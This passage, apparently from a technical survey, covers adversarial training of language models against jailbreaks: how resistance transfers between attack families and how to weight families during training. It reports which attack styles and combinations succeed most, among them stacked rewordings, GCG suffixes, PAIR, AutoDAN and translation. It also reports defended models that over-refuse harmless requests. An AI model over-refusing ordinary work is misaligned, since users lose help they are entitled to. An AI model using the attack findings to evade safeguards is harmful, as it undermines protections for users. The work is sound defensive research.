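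Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested whether resistance to some attack families carries over to others in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They used Egida, a dataset that combines 2,949 dangerous requests with about 20 attack styles. They trained four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with DPO, pairing each model's own unsafe answers with safe ones. No topic or attack style appeared in both training and testing.

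| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack styles | DeepInception; general and poetry distractions; instructions to act evil, avoid certain words or use short words; ReNeLLM's LaTeX and Python versions; past tense; structured formatting; technical report | DAN; seven FuzzLLM templates; ReNeLLM's teacher version |
| Topics | Violent crime; cybercrime; sexual content; hate; misinformation; dangerous acts and self-harm | Weapons and illegal substances; non-violent crime; health |

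Training on the full set lowered attack success rates on the unseen material by 10 to 30 points. Three of the four models got most of their improvement from the first 2,000 examples, while the smallest Qwen model kept improving steadily.

Attack success rates varied little by topic but much more by style. To see whether variety in the training data helped, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 styles (the table lists eleven, so the twelfth is presumably the plain request) and on 1, 2, 4 or 6 topics. More variety lowered success rates in some cases but brought no significant overall gain, and the number of examples mattered more.

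This is useful evidence against assuming that every extra style needs its own share of training. A modest benefit could still have been missed, because the judge model agreed with human raters only 78 per cent of the time. The most effective attack styles also differed between models, even within one model family, so a matrix measured on one defender may not apply well to another.

Optimised attacks also transfer easily between topics. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that suffixes optimised on cybercrime requests worked on 48 per cent of cybercrime requests, 79 per cent of requests in an "illegal" category and 100 per cent of misinformation requests. These figures measure the transfer of attacks rather than of resistance, but the paper's defence, which changes the model's internal representations, worked equally well within and across topics, cutting the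 success rate of reused suffixes from 51.3 to 1.8 per cent. Both studies support setting mixture weights by technique instead of topic.

### Training on plain harmful requests

A model may learn to resist some disguised attacks without training on any. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring a full transfer matrix in *AttentionSwitch*. Their method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of its attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. They trained each version on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

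The harmful prompts were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, suffixes optimised with GCG, a gradient method, or an equal mixture of the three. The tests covered nine attack families, including PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failed attempt. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

| Training attacks | Plain requests | Human-written | GCG suffixes | PAIR | All nine families |
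|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 42.8% | 30.5% | 51.1% | 28.8% |
| Plain requests | 0.7% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Human-written | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GCG suffixes | 0.9% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.3% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 3.4% |

Training on plain requests alone did almost as well as training on all three families. Human-written jailbreaks were the best single family to train on. They also had the highest initial success rate of the training families, so the simple rule of training on the most successful family would have worked in this case.

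Training on the mixture protected models less well against human-written jailbreaks than training on plain requests did, although a third of the mixture's attacks were of that kind. Most of the gap came from two of the five models. When a model learns from only 15 attacks, the particular examples may matter as much as the family they come from. When Obidov and colleagues used 60 attacks from the three families, the average success rate fell to just under 1 per cent.

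### Combining rewordings, suffixes and continuous attacks

Resistance transferred much less consistently in *MixAT* (2025), which compared models trained on different attacks. Some were trained on persuasive rewordings of a harmful request, one on GCG suffixes, and others on continuous attacks, which use gradients to change the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Continuous attacks need little computation, but the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any real text.

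The paper also reports results for two ways of combining rewordings with continuous attacks. One alternates between them, and the other stacks them by rewording the request and then changing the numbers that represent the reworded text. The table gives attack success rates for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the share of requests on which at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded.

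| Training attacks | Rewordings | PAIR | GCG suffixes | Human-written | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GCG suffixes | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
| Rewordings | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Continuous | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% |
| Alternating | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Stacked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

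Training on suffixes and training on rewordings each nearly eliminated successful attacks of the same kind, but an attacker who could try every kind of attack still succeeded on 77.5 per cent of requests. The suffix-trained model came from an earlier project with a different training recipe, so its results are less comparable than the others.

Stacking beat alternating by 7.5 points here and by 12.5 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With only 40 test requests, these gaps are three and five requests. Stacking also did better at most of the mixing proportions tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

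Training on stacked attacks makes sense because attackers can also combine techniques. When Tramèr and Boneh combined spread-out noise with small rotations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 56.0 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent when the attacker had to choose one or the other. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) finds that combined jailbreaks are often more effective, and recommends testing combinations as well as single techniques. A transfer matrix that tests each family only on its own would not show this weakness.

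The stacked defender was weakest against GCG suffixes, so the paper tested a training set in which they were a tenth of the examples. Their success rate fell from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent, and the share of requests on which at least one attack worked fell from 15.0 to 7.5 per cent. Training time on one processor rose from about 2 hours to 16. Giving a small weight to a family that the others do not cover can thus be very effective, but the matrix does not measure how long the attacks take to generate.

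Some of the broader resistance probably came from general caution. The original Zephyr model answered 98.8 per cent of a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The defender trained on rewordings answered 94.0 per cent, the stacked defender 74.0 per cent and the version with added suffixes 56.4 per cent.

The same paper contains a possible case of harmful transfer. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewordings raised the success rate of AutoDAN, which mutates prompts and keeps the ones that work, from 17.5 to 55.0 per cent. Plain requests and GCG suffixes also became somewhat more successful. However, rewordings still worked 35 per cent of the time after this training, so the model had not learned to resist them well. On the 14-billion-parameter version, the same kind of training cut AutoDAN's success rate from 37.5 per cent to zero.

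### Skills that attacks share

One explanation for these patterns is that attack families draw on a smaller set of shared skills, such as giving the model a persona, setting the request in fiction or presenting it as research. A defender would then resist an unfamiliar attack if its training had covered the skills that the attack uses.

Markasserithodi and colleagues favour this explanation for their results. Their attacker started without any jailbreak templates, so it had to find its own ways to frame requests. They trained a defender on its successful attacks and tested it on five families it had not seen: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, persuasive rewordings and translation into less common languages. The average score, which measures how specific and convincing the harmful answers are, fell by 43.2 per cent. They report that an otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed attack family did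 not generalise this way.

Translation was the exception. On one of the two test sets, its score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the shared-skills explanation, since translation hides a request without using any of the framing skills that the attacker discovered. But the rise could equally have come from training in English weakening the model's safety in other languages. The experiment shows that resistance carried over, but not whether shared skills were the reason.

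Dictionary learning offers a way to test the idea. It takes a numerical representation *x* of each attack and looks for a small set of skill vectors d_s such that every attack is approximately a sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx\sum_s c_s\,d_s,\qquad\text{with most } c_s=0.$$

If skills do explain transfer, the matrix should have a simple structure. Let P_is be how much training on family *i* improves resistance to skill *s*, and let U_js be how much family *j* depends on that skill. Then, roughly,

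$$T_{ij}\approx\sum_s P_{is}\,U_{js}.$$

For 20 families and four skills, this decomposition replaces 400 entries with 160 numbers. It would also let a developer predict resistance to a new family from the skills that family uses, before training on it. Summing over skills is a strong simplification, because a persona and a cipher may each fail alone but succeed together. The skills could also turn out to describe topic or writing style instead of technique. A developer could test whether the decomposition is useful by predicting the success rates of families left out of the analysis.

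### From prompt injections to jailbreaks

Jailbreaks and prompt injections look related, since both try to make a model follow an instruction it should not. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) trained models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's and to ignore any instructions in web pages or tool results. The training data included several kinds of prompt injection but deliberately left out jailbreaks, which were used to test generalisation.

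*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) reports a discouraging result for models that also learned an instruction hierarchy without any training data aimed at jailbreaks. When tested with adaptive jailbreaks on 50 malicious requests, the models almost completely failed to respond safely. Learning which instructions have priority was not enough to protect them from these attacks, though the result does not rule out a smaller benefit against weaker jailbreaks.

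Jailbreaks and injections require different safe responses, which may limit transfer between them. The harmful request in a jailbreak also often comes from the user, whose instructions the model normally follows, so learning to ignore instructions in web pages does not help.

Training only on jailbreaks could even make a defender worse at handling injections. It might refuse to summarise an email because the email contains an attack. A matrix that records only whether the attacker got what they wanted would count this refusal as a success for the defender, so columns for injections should also record whether the defender completed the user's task. Until a developer has measured transfer between jailbreaks and injections on their own model, giving each its own weight is safer.

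### Why the results differ

Egida and *MixAT* seem to disagree about whether training needs a variety of attacks, but Egida tested transfer between more similar attacks. Its test set includes a version of ReNeLLM that wraps the request in a teaching scenario, and its training set includes two other versions of ReNeLLM. Most of the other styles in both sets also place a readable request inside a fixed template. The optimised suffixes and persuasive rewordings in *MixAT* are much less alike, and transfer between them was poor.

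Testing with fixed attacks also overstates transfer. The figures above for the plain-request version of the defence in Obidov and colleagues come from prompts that were apparently prepared against the undefended models. When the attacks could adapt to the defended models, PAIR's average success rate rose from 6.2 to 18.5 per cent and GCG's from 4.4 to 11.1 per cent. Both rates were still far below the 51.1 and 30.5 per cent measured on the undefended models, so a large part of the transfer was real.

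Markasserithodi and colleagues saw a similar difference. Stored PAIR prompts never worked on their defender, but when PAIR could respond to the defender's refusals, its score was only 20 to 28 per cent lower than against the original model.

The training method matters even when the examples are the same. Obidov and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning of the whole model, on the same 30 examples used for their own method, blocked 96.1 per cent of attacks, about as many as their method did. But the fine-tuned models gave helpful answers to only 24.6 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 97.7 per cent for their method. In one extreme case, a fine-tuned model resisted every family of attack because it had stopped being useful, blocking 99.95 per cent of attacks but answering only 1.2 per cent of ordinary requests.

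Keeping attacks up to date can matter as much as choosing the families. *MixAT* normally generates its attacks against the current defender. When it instead generated them all in advance against the original Llama model, the share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 25.0 to 52.5 per cent. A developer who measures transfer with stored attacks may therefore underestimate what a family could contribute if its attacks were updated as the defender changed.

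Low starting rates also distort comparisons. In the experiment by Obidov and colleagues, training on suffixes cut the success rate of plain requests by 8.7 percentage points and that of human-written jailbreaks by 36.5 points. The second drop is about four times as large, but plain requests started at only 9.6 per cent, so their rate could not have fallen much further. As a proportion of the starting rate (T_ij / a_j), the drops were similar, at 90 and 85 per cent.

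Proportional reductions are very noisy when few attacks worked before training. If 4 of 40 attacks succeed before training, one extra success afterwards changes the reduction by 25 percentage points. On one of the four benchmarks used with Egida, fewer than 10 per cent of attacks worked on any of the original models, so variety in training had little room to show a benefit. If nearly every attack in a test already fails, a developer can make the families easier to compare by giving the attacker more attempts or letting it adapt.

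## Setting the weight of each attack family

A developer who knows how training on each attack family affects the others must still decide each family's share of the training, which is its mixture weight w_k in the defender's loss. Every rule for setting these weights rests on an assumption about where training will help most, and the assumptions differ sharply even in a small case. Suppose a defender faces three attack families: weak attacks that succeed 5 per cent of the time, middling ones that succeed 50 per cent and strong ones that succeed 98 per cent.

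### Equal weights

The simplest rule gives each of the K families a weight of 1/K, so the defender minimises the average loss over families. It needs no measurements, but it assumes that all the families matter about equally and need about the same amount of training. Its typical failure, as with an unscheduled pool, is that a good average hides one family that still succeeds almost every time.

Computing the average at every step means generating attacks from all K families. Choosing one family at random for each step is K times cheaper. If the developer picks family k with probability w_k, the expected gradient is

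$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_k]=\sum_k w_k\nabla L_k,$$

which is the gradient of the full weighted loss. The bet is that the errors of single steps cancel out before they do any harm. They may not, because several steps in a row can neglect a family. With ten families in equal shares, any particular family has a 12 per cent chance of not appearing in the next 20 steps. A developer with a stored pool can avoid this by filling every batch with fixed proportions of each family.

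### Weights based on success rates

Three rules use the measured success rate a_k of each family. One makes the weight proportional to it:

$$w_k=\frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Another trains only on the family with the highest success rate. The third makes the weight proportional to learnability, a_k(1−a_k), the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome:

$$w_k=\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{\sum_j a_j(1-a_j)}.$$

The last column of the table gives the share of GRPO groups that would contain both safe and unsafe responses, and so give a learning signal. The calculation assumes eight responses per group and the same success rate for every attack in a family.

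| Rule | Weak (0.05) | Middling (0.50) | Strong (0.98) | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 49% |
| In proportion to success | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 43% |
| Worst family only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15% |
| In proportion to learnability | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 84% |

Weighting attack families by success rate is based on the assumption that the defender has the most left to learn from families that often succeed. That is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning, where someone has written a safe response to every strong attack. It is a poor assumption under GRPO, because 64 per cent of the training goes to a family for which 85 per cent of groups give the defender no learning signal. The weak family gets only 3 per cent of the training, although an attacker with 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed with it.

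Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, applied this rule to image classifiers. For each batch, they choose one kind of attack with a probability proportional to the classifier's recent error rate against it. The error rates come from attacks that training already runs, so the rule needs no extra measurements. But a family with a small weight rarely appears, so its estimated success rate goes out of date.

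The worst-family rule is based on the assumption that attackers will find the model's weakest point and that training can fix it. When the rule works, the strongest attacks become less successful until the middling ones succeed more often, and training then switches to those. When two families have similar success rates, measurement noise determines which one is selected. With 100 attempts per family, the difference between two success rates near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so training may switch back and forth between two families that are equally hard to resist.

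Weighting by learnability assumes that the defender gains most from attacks that draw a mix of safe and unsafe responses. This makes the best use of GRPO here, but it gives the strong family just 6 per cent of the training, even though that family is the most dangerous to neglect. The approach works only if a little training on the strong attacks, or transfer from the middling family, lowers their success rate enough for them to start producing a training signal.

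### Raising the weight of families that lag behind

Switching all of the training to the worst family at each step is abrupt. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, has the same goal but changes the weights gradually. It treats training as a contest between the defender, which tries to lower the loss, and an imaginary opponent that chooses the weights to raise it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k L_k(\theta).$$

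The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the family with the highest loss, so the defender is minimising its worst family's loss. Instead of letting the opponent jump there at once, the algorithm multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the family's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\,e^{\eta L_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

This is an exponentiated-gradient update, and η sets how fast the weights move. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version after finding that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. The paper proves that the new algorithm converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the proof is encouraging for language models but doesn't guarantee convergence.

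The same three families can start with equal weights, with η set to 0.1 and success rates used in place of the losses. If the success rates stayed the same, the weights would be 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65 after 20 updates and 0.01, 0.08 and 0.91 after 50. If training then cuts the strong attacks' success rate to 30 per cent while the middling ones stay at 50, the strong family keeps the largest weight for another 120 updates, because the weights depend on the whole history of losses. This smooths out noise but makes the schedule slow to respond when the model gets better at resisting a family.

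Updating the weights from success rates is also safer than updating them from losses. If a family's loss is high only because of how its target responses are worded, group DRO would keep adding weight to that family.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on data in which a misleading cue usually pointed to the right answer. In one dataset, most waterbirds appeared in front of water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The table gives each model's test accuracy on the group it handled worst, with each method tuned separately.

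| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal share for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than with ordinary training. Equal shares did nearly as well as group DRO on the images but worse than ordinary training on the sentences, apparently because they overemphasised a rare group. Each group was a combination of a label and a misleading cue, so the results support the method in general rather than its use on attack families.

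The gains also depended on stopping training early or penalising large parameters heavily. Without such limits, the networks fitted almost every training example in every group. Even the worst group's training loss was then close to zero, so changing the group weights had little effect. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Something similar probably happened in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, where networks trained to resist several kinds of image attack reached 100 per cent accuracy on the attacked training images but only about 60 per cent on attacked test images. A large language model can easily memorise a few thousand attacks, so a developer should update the weights using success rates on attacks that the model has not been trained on.

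A model memorises small families sooner, so they need particular care. Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_k to the loss of a group with n_k examples before comparing groups, where C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 1, this adds 0.1 to the loss of a family of 100 attacks and 0.01 to that of a family of 10,000. In one comparison on the bird images, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, but too large a C improved performance on the small groups while reducing it on the large ones.

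For neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that lead training to the defender with the lowest worst-case loss. Suppose there are three possible defenders. One has a loss of 0 on family A and 1 on family B, another has the reverse, and a third has 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-case loss. But for any fixed weights that sum to 1, one of the other two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimising the weighted loss never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give an example of this kind. This is a reason to adjust the weights during training, although nothing guarantees that doing so will produce the balanced defender either.

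### Following recent progress

None of these rules checks whether training on a family is working. A bandit algorithm can. The name comes from a gambler who has to work out which of several slot machines pays best while still playing them. Here each family is a machine, and the payoff r_k is the fall in its success rate since the last measurement. The algorithm keeps a running average of the payoffs,

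$$Q_k\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_k+\alpha\,r_k,$$

and gives more weight to families with a higher Q_k. It reserves a small share of the training for random exploration, because a family that has stalled may start to improve later.

Suppose the last hundred training steps cut the success rate of the weak attacks from 0.06 to 0.05 and that of the middling ones from 0.54 to 0.50, while the strong ones stayed at 0.98. Dividing nine tenths of the training in proportion to progress and the rest equally gives weights of 0.21, 0.75 and 0.03. These are close to the weights that learnability would give, but they are based on recent progress. If the middling attacks had stalled at 50 per cent because their target responses contradicted one another, learnability would still give them 79 per cent of the training, while the progress rule would soon cut their share to about 3 per cent.

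Weighting families by recent progress assumes that a family that has just improved will keep improving. Measured progress is very noisy because it is a small difference between two estimates. With 200 attempts per measurement, the fall from 0.54 to 0.50 has a standard error of 5 points, which is larger than the fall itself. Reducing that error to 1 point takes about 5,000 attempts per measurement. The rule can also give weight to the wrong family. If training on the middling attacks makes the weak ones less successful, the weak family's weight rises even though training on it contributed nothing. A family that the defender is forgetting has negative progress, so a simple version of the rule lowers its weight when it should raise it. Using the absolute size of the change avoids this.

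Most published bandits for language models don't measure progress. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, use the variance of the rewards as the payoff, which lets them estimate learnability with little compute. They group mathematics problems into a tree of types and subtypes by the model's internal representation of each problem. Every branch has an estimated payoff and an uncertainty. To fill one place in a batch, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree, draws a random value for each branch based on its estimate and uncertainty, follows the branch with the highest value, and repeats until it reaches a single problem. Uncertain branches sometimes get high values, so the algorithm keeps exploring.

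The estimates have to keep up with a changing model. McKenzie and colleagues divide each new result's distance from the estimate by the estimate's uncertainty to get its surprise, s, then multiply the weight of the old evidence by exp(−s²). If the old evidence is worth ten observations, a result that matches the estimate counts for one eleventh of the new estimate, while one with s = 1.5 counts for nearly half. The results also update the branches above, so trying one problem changes the odds of picking similar ones.

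McKenzie and colleagues tested the method on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. It raised the share of problems that gave a learning signal by about 40 per cent, in relative terms, over uniform sampling. A simpler bandit that did not use the tree did about as well on this measure but trained more on common types of problem. No method was best on every final test. The tree-based one did well on science questions outside the training data and less well on several mathematics benchmarks.

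A tree of attacks would remove the need to choose between broad and narrow families. The algorithm could share results across a broad branch while data are scarce, then distinguish subtypes once it has more. The tree would have to group attacks by technique, but a model's internal representations might group them by topic instead.

### Tests on image classifiers

Researchers compared several of these rules on image classifiers before anyone tried them on language models. Tramèr and Boneh proposed the first two. One trains on the average loss over all kinds of attack, and the other generates every kind for each image and trains only on the strongest:

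$$\text{average: }\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\tfrac1K\sum_k \ell_k(x)\Bigr],\qquad\text{maximum: }\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_k \ell_k(x)\Bigr].$$

Here ℓ_k(x) is the loss on image x under attack k. The maximum rule chooses an attack separately for each image, whereas the worst-family rule chooses one for all images. If attack A works on half of the images and attack B on the other half, the maximum rule trains on both attacks, while the worst-family rule picks one and ignores the images on which only the other works. On CIFAR-10, against an attacker who could choose spread-out or concentrated noise, the average rule reached 59.4 per cent accuracy, slightly below the maximum rule's 61.1 per cent.

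Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) found both rules unreliable in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They added a third kind of noise, which is limited by the overall size of the change and falls between the other two. On handwritten digits, the maximum rule beat the average by 42.1 to 34.9 per cent, but on CIFAR-10 the average won by 40.6 to 34.9. The maximum rule was also hard to tune, passing 40 per cent on the digits in only a tenth of the settings they tried.

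Maini and colleagues' alternative, multi steepest descent, combines the attacks instead of weighting them. At each step of the search for a damaging image, it tries one move of each kind and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The resulting attack can be stronger than any that uses only one kind of move. They report 58.4 per cent accuracy on the digits and 47.0 per cent on CIFAR-10.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) changes the loss as well. A classifier that resists one kind of noise quickly loses some of that resistance when it trains on another. RAMP trains on the stronger of two attacks and, for images that the classifier gets right under the first kind of noise, adds a penalty for the divergence between its predictions under the two kinds. This pulls the predictions under the second kind towards the correct ones. After each pass through the data, RAMP also blends in the part of an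 ordinary, attack-free update that points the same way as the adversarial update.

The table compares the methods on one moderate-sized network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. For attacked accuracy, the attacker can choose any of the three kinds of noise for each image. Training times are relative to Croce and Hein's method and come from two sets of measurements.

| Training rule | Accuracy without attack | Attacked accuracy | Training time |
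|---|---|---|---|
| One random kind per batch | 83.9% | 40.4% | 1.0 |
| Average of all kinds | 84.6% | 40.1% | 3.0 |
| Strongest kind for each image | 80.4% | 44.0% | 2.9 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 43.9% | 1.9 |
| Croce and Hein | 82.2% | 42.4% | 1.0 |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 44.6% | 2.0 |

Computing the average takes three times as long as picking one kind at random and brings no improvement. Concentrating on the strongest attack adds about 4 points but lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. Multi steepest descent is still faster than the maximum rule, but the large advantage that Maini and colleagues reported for it has disappeared. That advantage probably depended a good deal on their set-up or tuning. RAMP's lead over the maximum rule is also within the variation between runs. Its lead over Croce and Hein's method was clearer on larger networks that already resisted one kind of noise,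 for example 52.7 against 47.9 per cent.

Croce and Hein come within 2.2 points of the best result with the least computation, but their success-based weights may not be the reason. Their method also leaves out the intermediate kind of noise, and they say that simply alternating between the other two already works well when training from scratch. The adaptive weights matter more in a short fine-tuning run. One of their starting networks had an error rate of about 52 per cent under spread-out noise and 92 per cent under concentrated noise, which would give weights of roughly 0.36 and 0.64.

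Croce and Hein left out the intermediate noise on geometric grounds. A linear classifier that resists both extreme kinds, at the strengths they used, also resists intermediate noise up to a size of about 0.62, and the tests used 0.5. When Jiang and Singh later raised the size to 1.5, the accuracy of Croce and Hein's method under attack fell to 25.5 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the maximum rule and 37.1 per cent for RAMP. Giving a family no weight because others cover it is therefore safe only up to the attack strength at which that coverage has been measured.

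Generating every kind of attack for each example would take far more compute with language models. The search-based training described earlier allows 240 attempts per example. At that rate, ten attack families would need 2,400 attempts for each harmful request, and the maximum rule would keep only one of the ten resulting attacks.

### Weighting individual attacks by loss

WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, brings worst-case weighting to language models. It gives a weight to each attack in a batch and takes no account of families. Let P be the ordinary distribution, in which every attack in the batch counts equally, and Q a reweighted one. Zhang and colleagues train the defender against the worst Q that stays close to P:

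$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Bigr\}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when Q equals P. The KL ball is the set of distributions within ε of P. The constant κ adds a mild penalty for moving away from P, which keeps the calculation numerically stable.

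Searching over every possible Q sounds expensive, but a standard result called convex duality turns the search into a problem with a single unknown, λ:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The second term is a log-sum-exp, a smooth function that lies between the average loss and the largest one. Differentiating it with respect to the defender's parameters gives a weighted sum of the individual gradients, with weights

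$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)}}.$$

Three attacks with losses of 1, 2 and 4 get weights of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 if λ+κ is 5, and 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 if it is 1. As λ+κ approaches zero, the weight of the attack with the highest loss approaches 1. The developer normally sets ε, and the calculation then determines λ. With ε = 0.1 and a small κ, the weights are 0.19, 0.27 and 0.54.

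One version of WARDEN learns λ slowly alongside the defender, and the other solves for the best λ at every step. Neither changes how the base method generates attacks. Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to three base methods that use continuous attacks. CAPO is a form of preference training that uses no harmless data. CAT adds a separate loss on harmless requests, and MixAT also rewords the harmful ones. In the table, attack success is the average over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG suffixes, and the last column is the score on 40 simple harmless queries. Each cell gives the figure without WARDEN, then with it.

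| Model and base method | How WARDEN sets λ | Attack success | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Solved each step | 22.62% → 12.13% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Solved each step | 44.12% → 20.63% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | Solved each step | 10% → 5.75% | 100% → 95% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.25% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Solved each step | 6.25% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
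| Llama-3-8B, *MixAT* | Learned | 3.125% → 1.25% | 90% → 100% |

The Mistral result with CAPO is the most convincing. All four kinds of attack became less successful and the defender lost hardly any usefulness, although plain harmful requests still worked 32.5 per cent of the time. Zephyr showed a similar gain and the Llama-3 defender resisted every attack, but both collapsed on harmless queries, so an unknown part of their robustness is just refusal. Over-refusal is avoidable, since with *MixAT* the Llama-3 model improved in both robustness and usefulness.

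Small differences in the table mean little. The attack tests used 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points on most of the individual attacks. The publicly released CAT-trained Llama-3 model had an average attack success rate of 1.25 per cent, while the retrained version used as the baseline here had 6.25 per cent. That 5-point gap is bigger than several of WARDEN's gains. Llama-3 without CAT training had a rate of 5 per cent, which is also lower than the retrained baseline's.

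On Mistral, WARDEN's results depended heavily on how it chose λ. With CAPO, average attack success was about 21 per cent when WARDEN solved for λ at each step, 37 per cent when it learned λ from a starting value of 5, and 54 per cent when λ was fixed at 5. Fixing λ at 5 was worse than using CAPO without reweighting.

WARDEN weights individual examples, so it cannot guarantee a family any particular share of the total weight. If a family makes up 1 per cent of a batch and each of its attacks gets ten times the usual weight, the family gets only about 9 per cent of the total, and a family missing from the batch gets none. A developer could instead apply the same formula to family averages. With ε = 0.1 and success rates in place of losses, the weak, middling and strong families would get weights of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53, a much more even split than group DRO eventually produces.

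### When the worst attacks cannot be learned

All worst-case rules give more training to families whose loss stays high, even when it stays high because the target responses are wrong or the task has no consistent answer. For example, no defender can get its loss below about 0.69 on the ambiguous emails from the earlier discussion of losses. Suppose training reduces the loss on two other families to 0.1. With η = 0.01, group DRO multiplies the ambiguous family's weight by e^0.0059 relative to each of the others at every update. If all three families start with equal weights, the ambiguous family gets more than 99 per cent of the training after 1,000 updates, even though the defender cannot improve on it.

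When Zhang and colleagues widened the KL ball on Mistral, attack success fell until ε was about 0.1 and then rose again. They suspect that stronger reweighting concentrated on a few high-loss examples. This gives the objection some support, although it does not show that those examples were mislabelled or unlearnable. Sagawa and colleagues point out that an opponent free to reweight single examples can construct a worst case unlike any real test, whereas an opponent limited to whole groups is much less able to do so. Grouping helps against scattered labelling errors, which average out within a family, but not when an entire family has bad targets.

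A floor is the easiest safeguard. If every family keeps at least a share f, the weights become

$$w_k'=f+(1-Kf)\,w_k.$$

With a floor of f = 0.05, the worst-family rule gives the three families weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 instead of 0, 0 and 1. The floor keeps the other two families in the defender's training, but the strong family still gets 90% of the training whether or not the defender can learn it.

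A cap on each family's weight limits that waste. A maximum of 0.5 changes the weights in proportion to success from 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64 to 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The KL ball works as a soft cap on single examples. In a batch of 64 attacks, each has 1.6 per cent of the weight under equal weighting, and ε = 0.1 stops any one of them from taking more than about 10 per cent, however high its loss. With ε = 0.8, the largest value Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, a single mislabelled attack could take about a third. A cap also slows progress on a family that really is both hard and learnable.

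Smoothing reduces the effect of noisy measurements. A developer can average each success rate over several measurements, or move the weights only a tenth of the way towards their new values each time, so that one unlucky measurement changes little. A family with permanently bad targets looks bad in every measurement, so smoothing only slows the growth of its weight. To detect such a family, the developer needs evidence about learnability, such as the progress measure above. If a family has had a third of the training for several hundred steps and its success rate on unseen attacks has not moved, it makes sense to cut its weight to the floor and have somebody read the examples. The floor should stay, because the attacks may become learnable later.

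Harmless prompts need a share of their own, outside the contest for weight. At the start of training the defender answers them well, so their loss is low and any worst-case rule would push them aside. If a harmless prompt has a loss of 0.2 and an attack has a loss of 3, WARDEN's formula with λ+κ = 1 would give the attack 16 times as much weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore reweight only the attacks and add the harmless loss separately:

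$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{attacks, reweighted}}+\alpha_u L_{\text{harmless}}.$$

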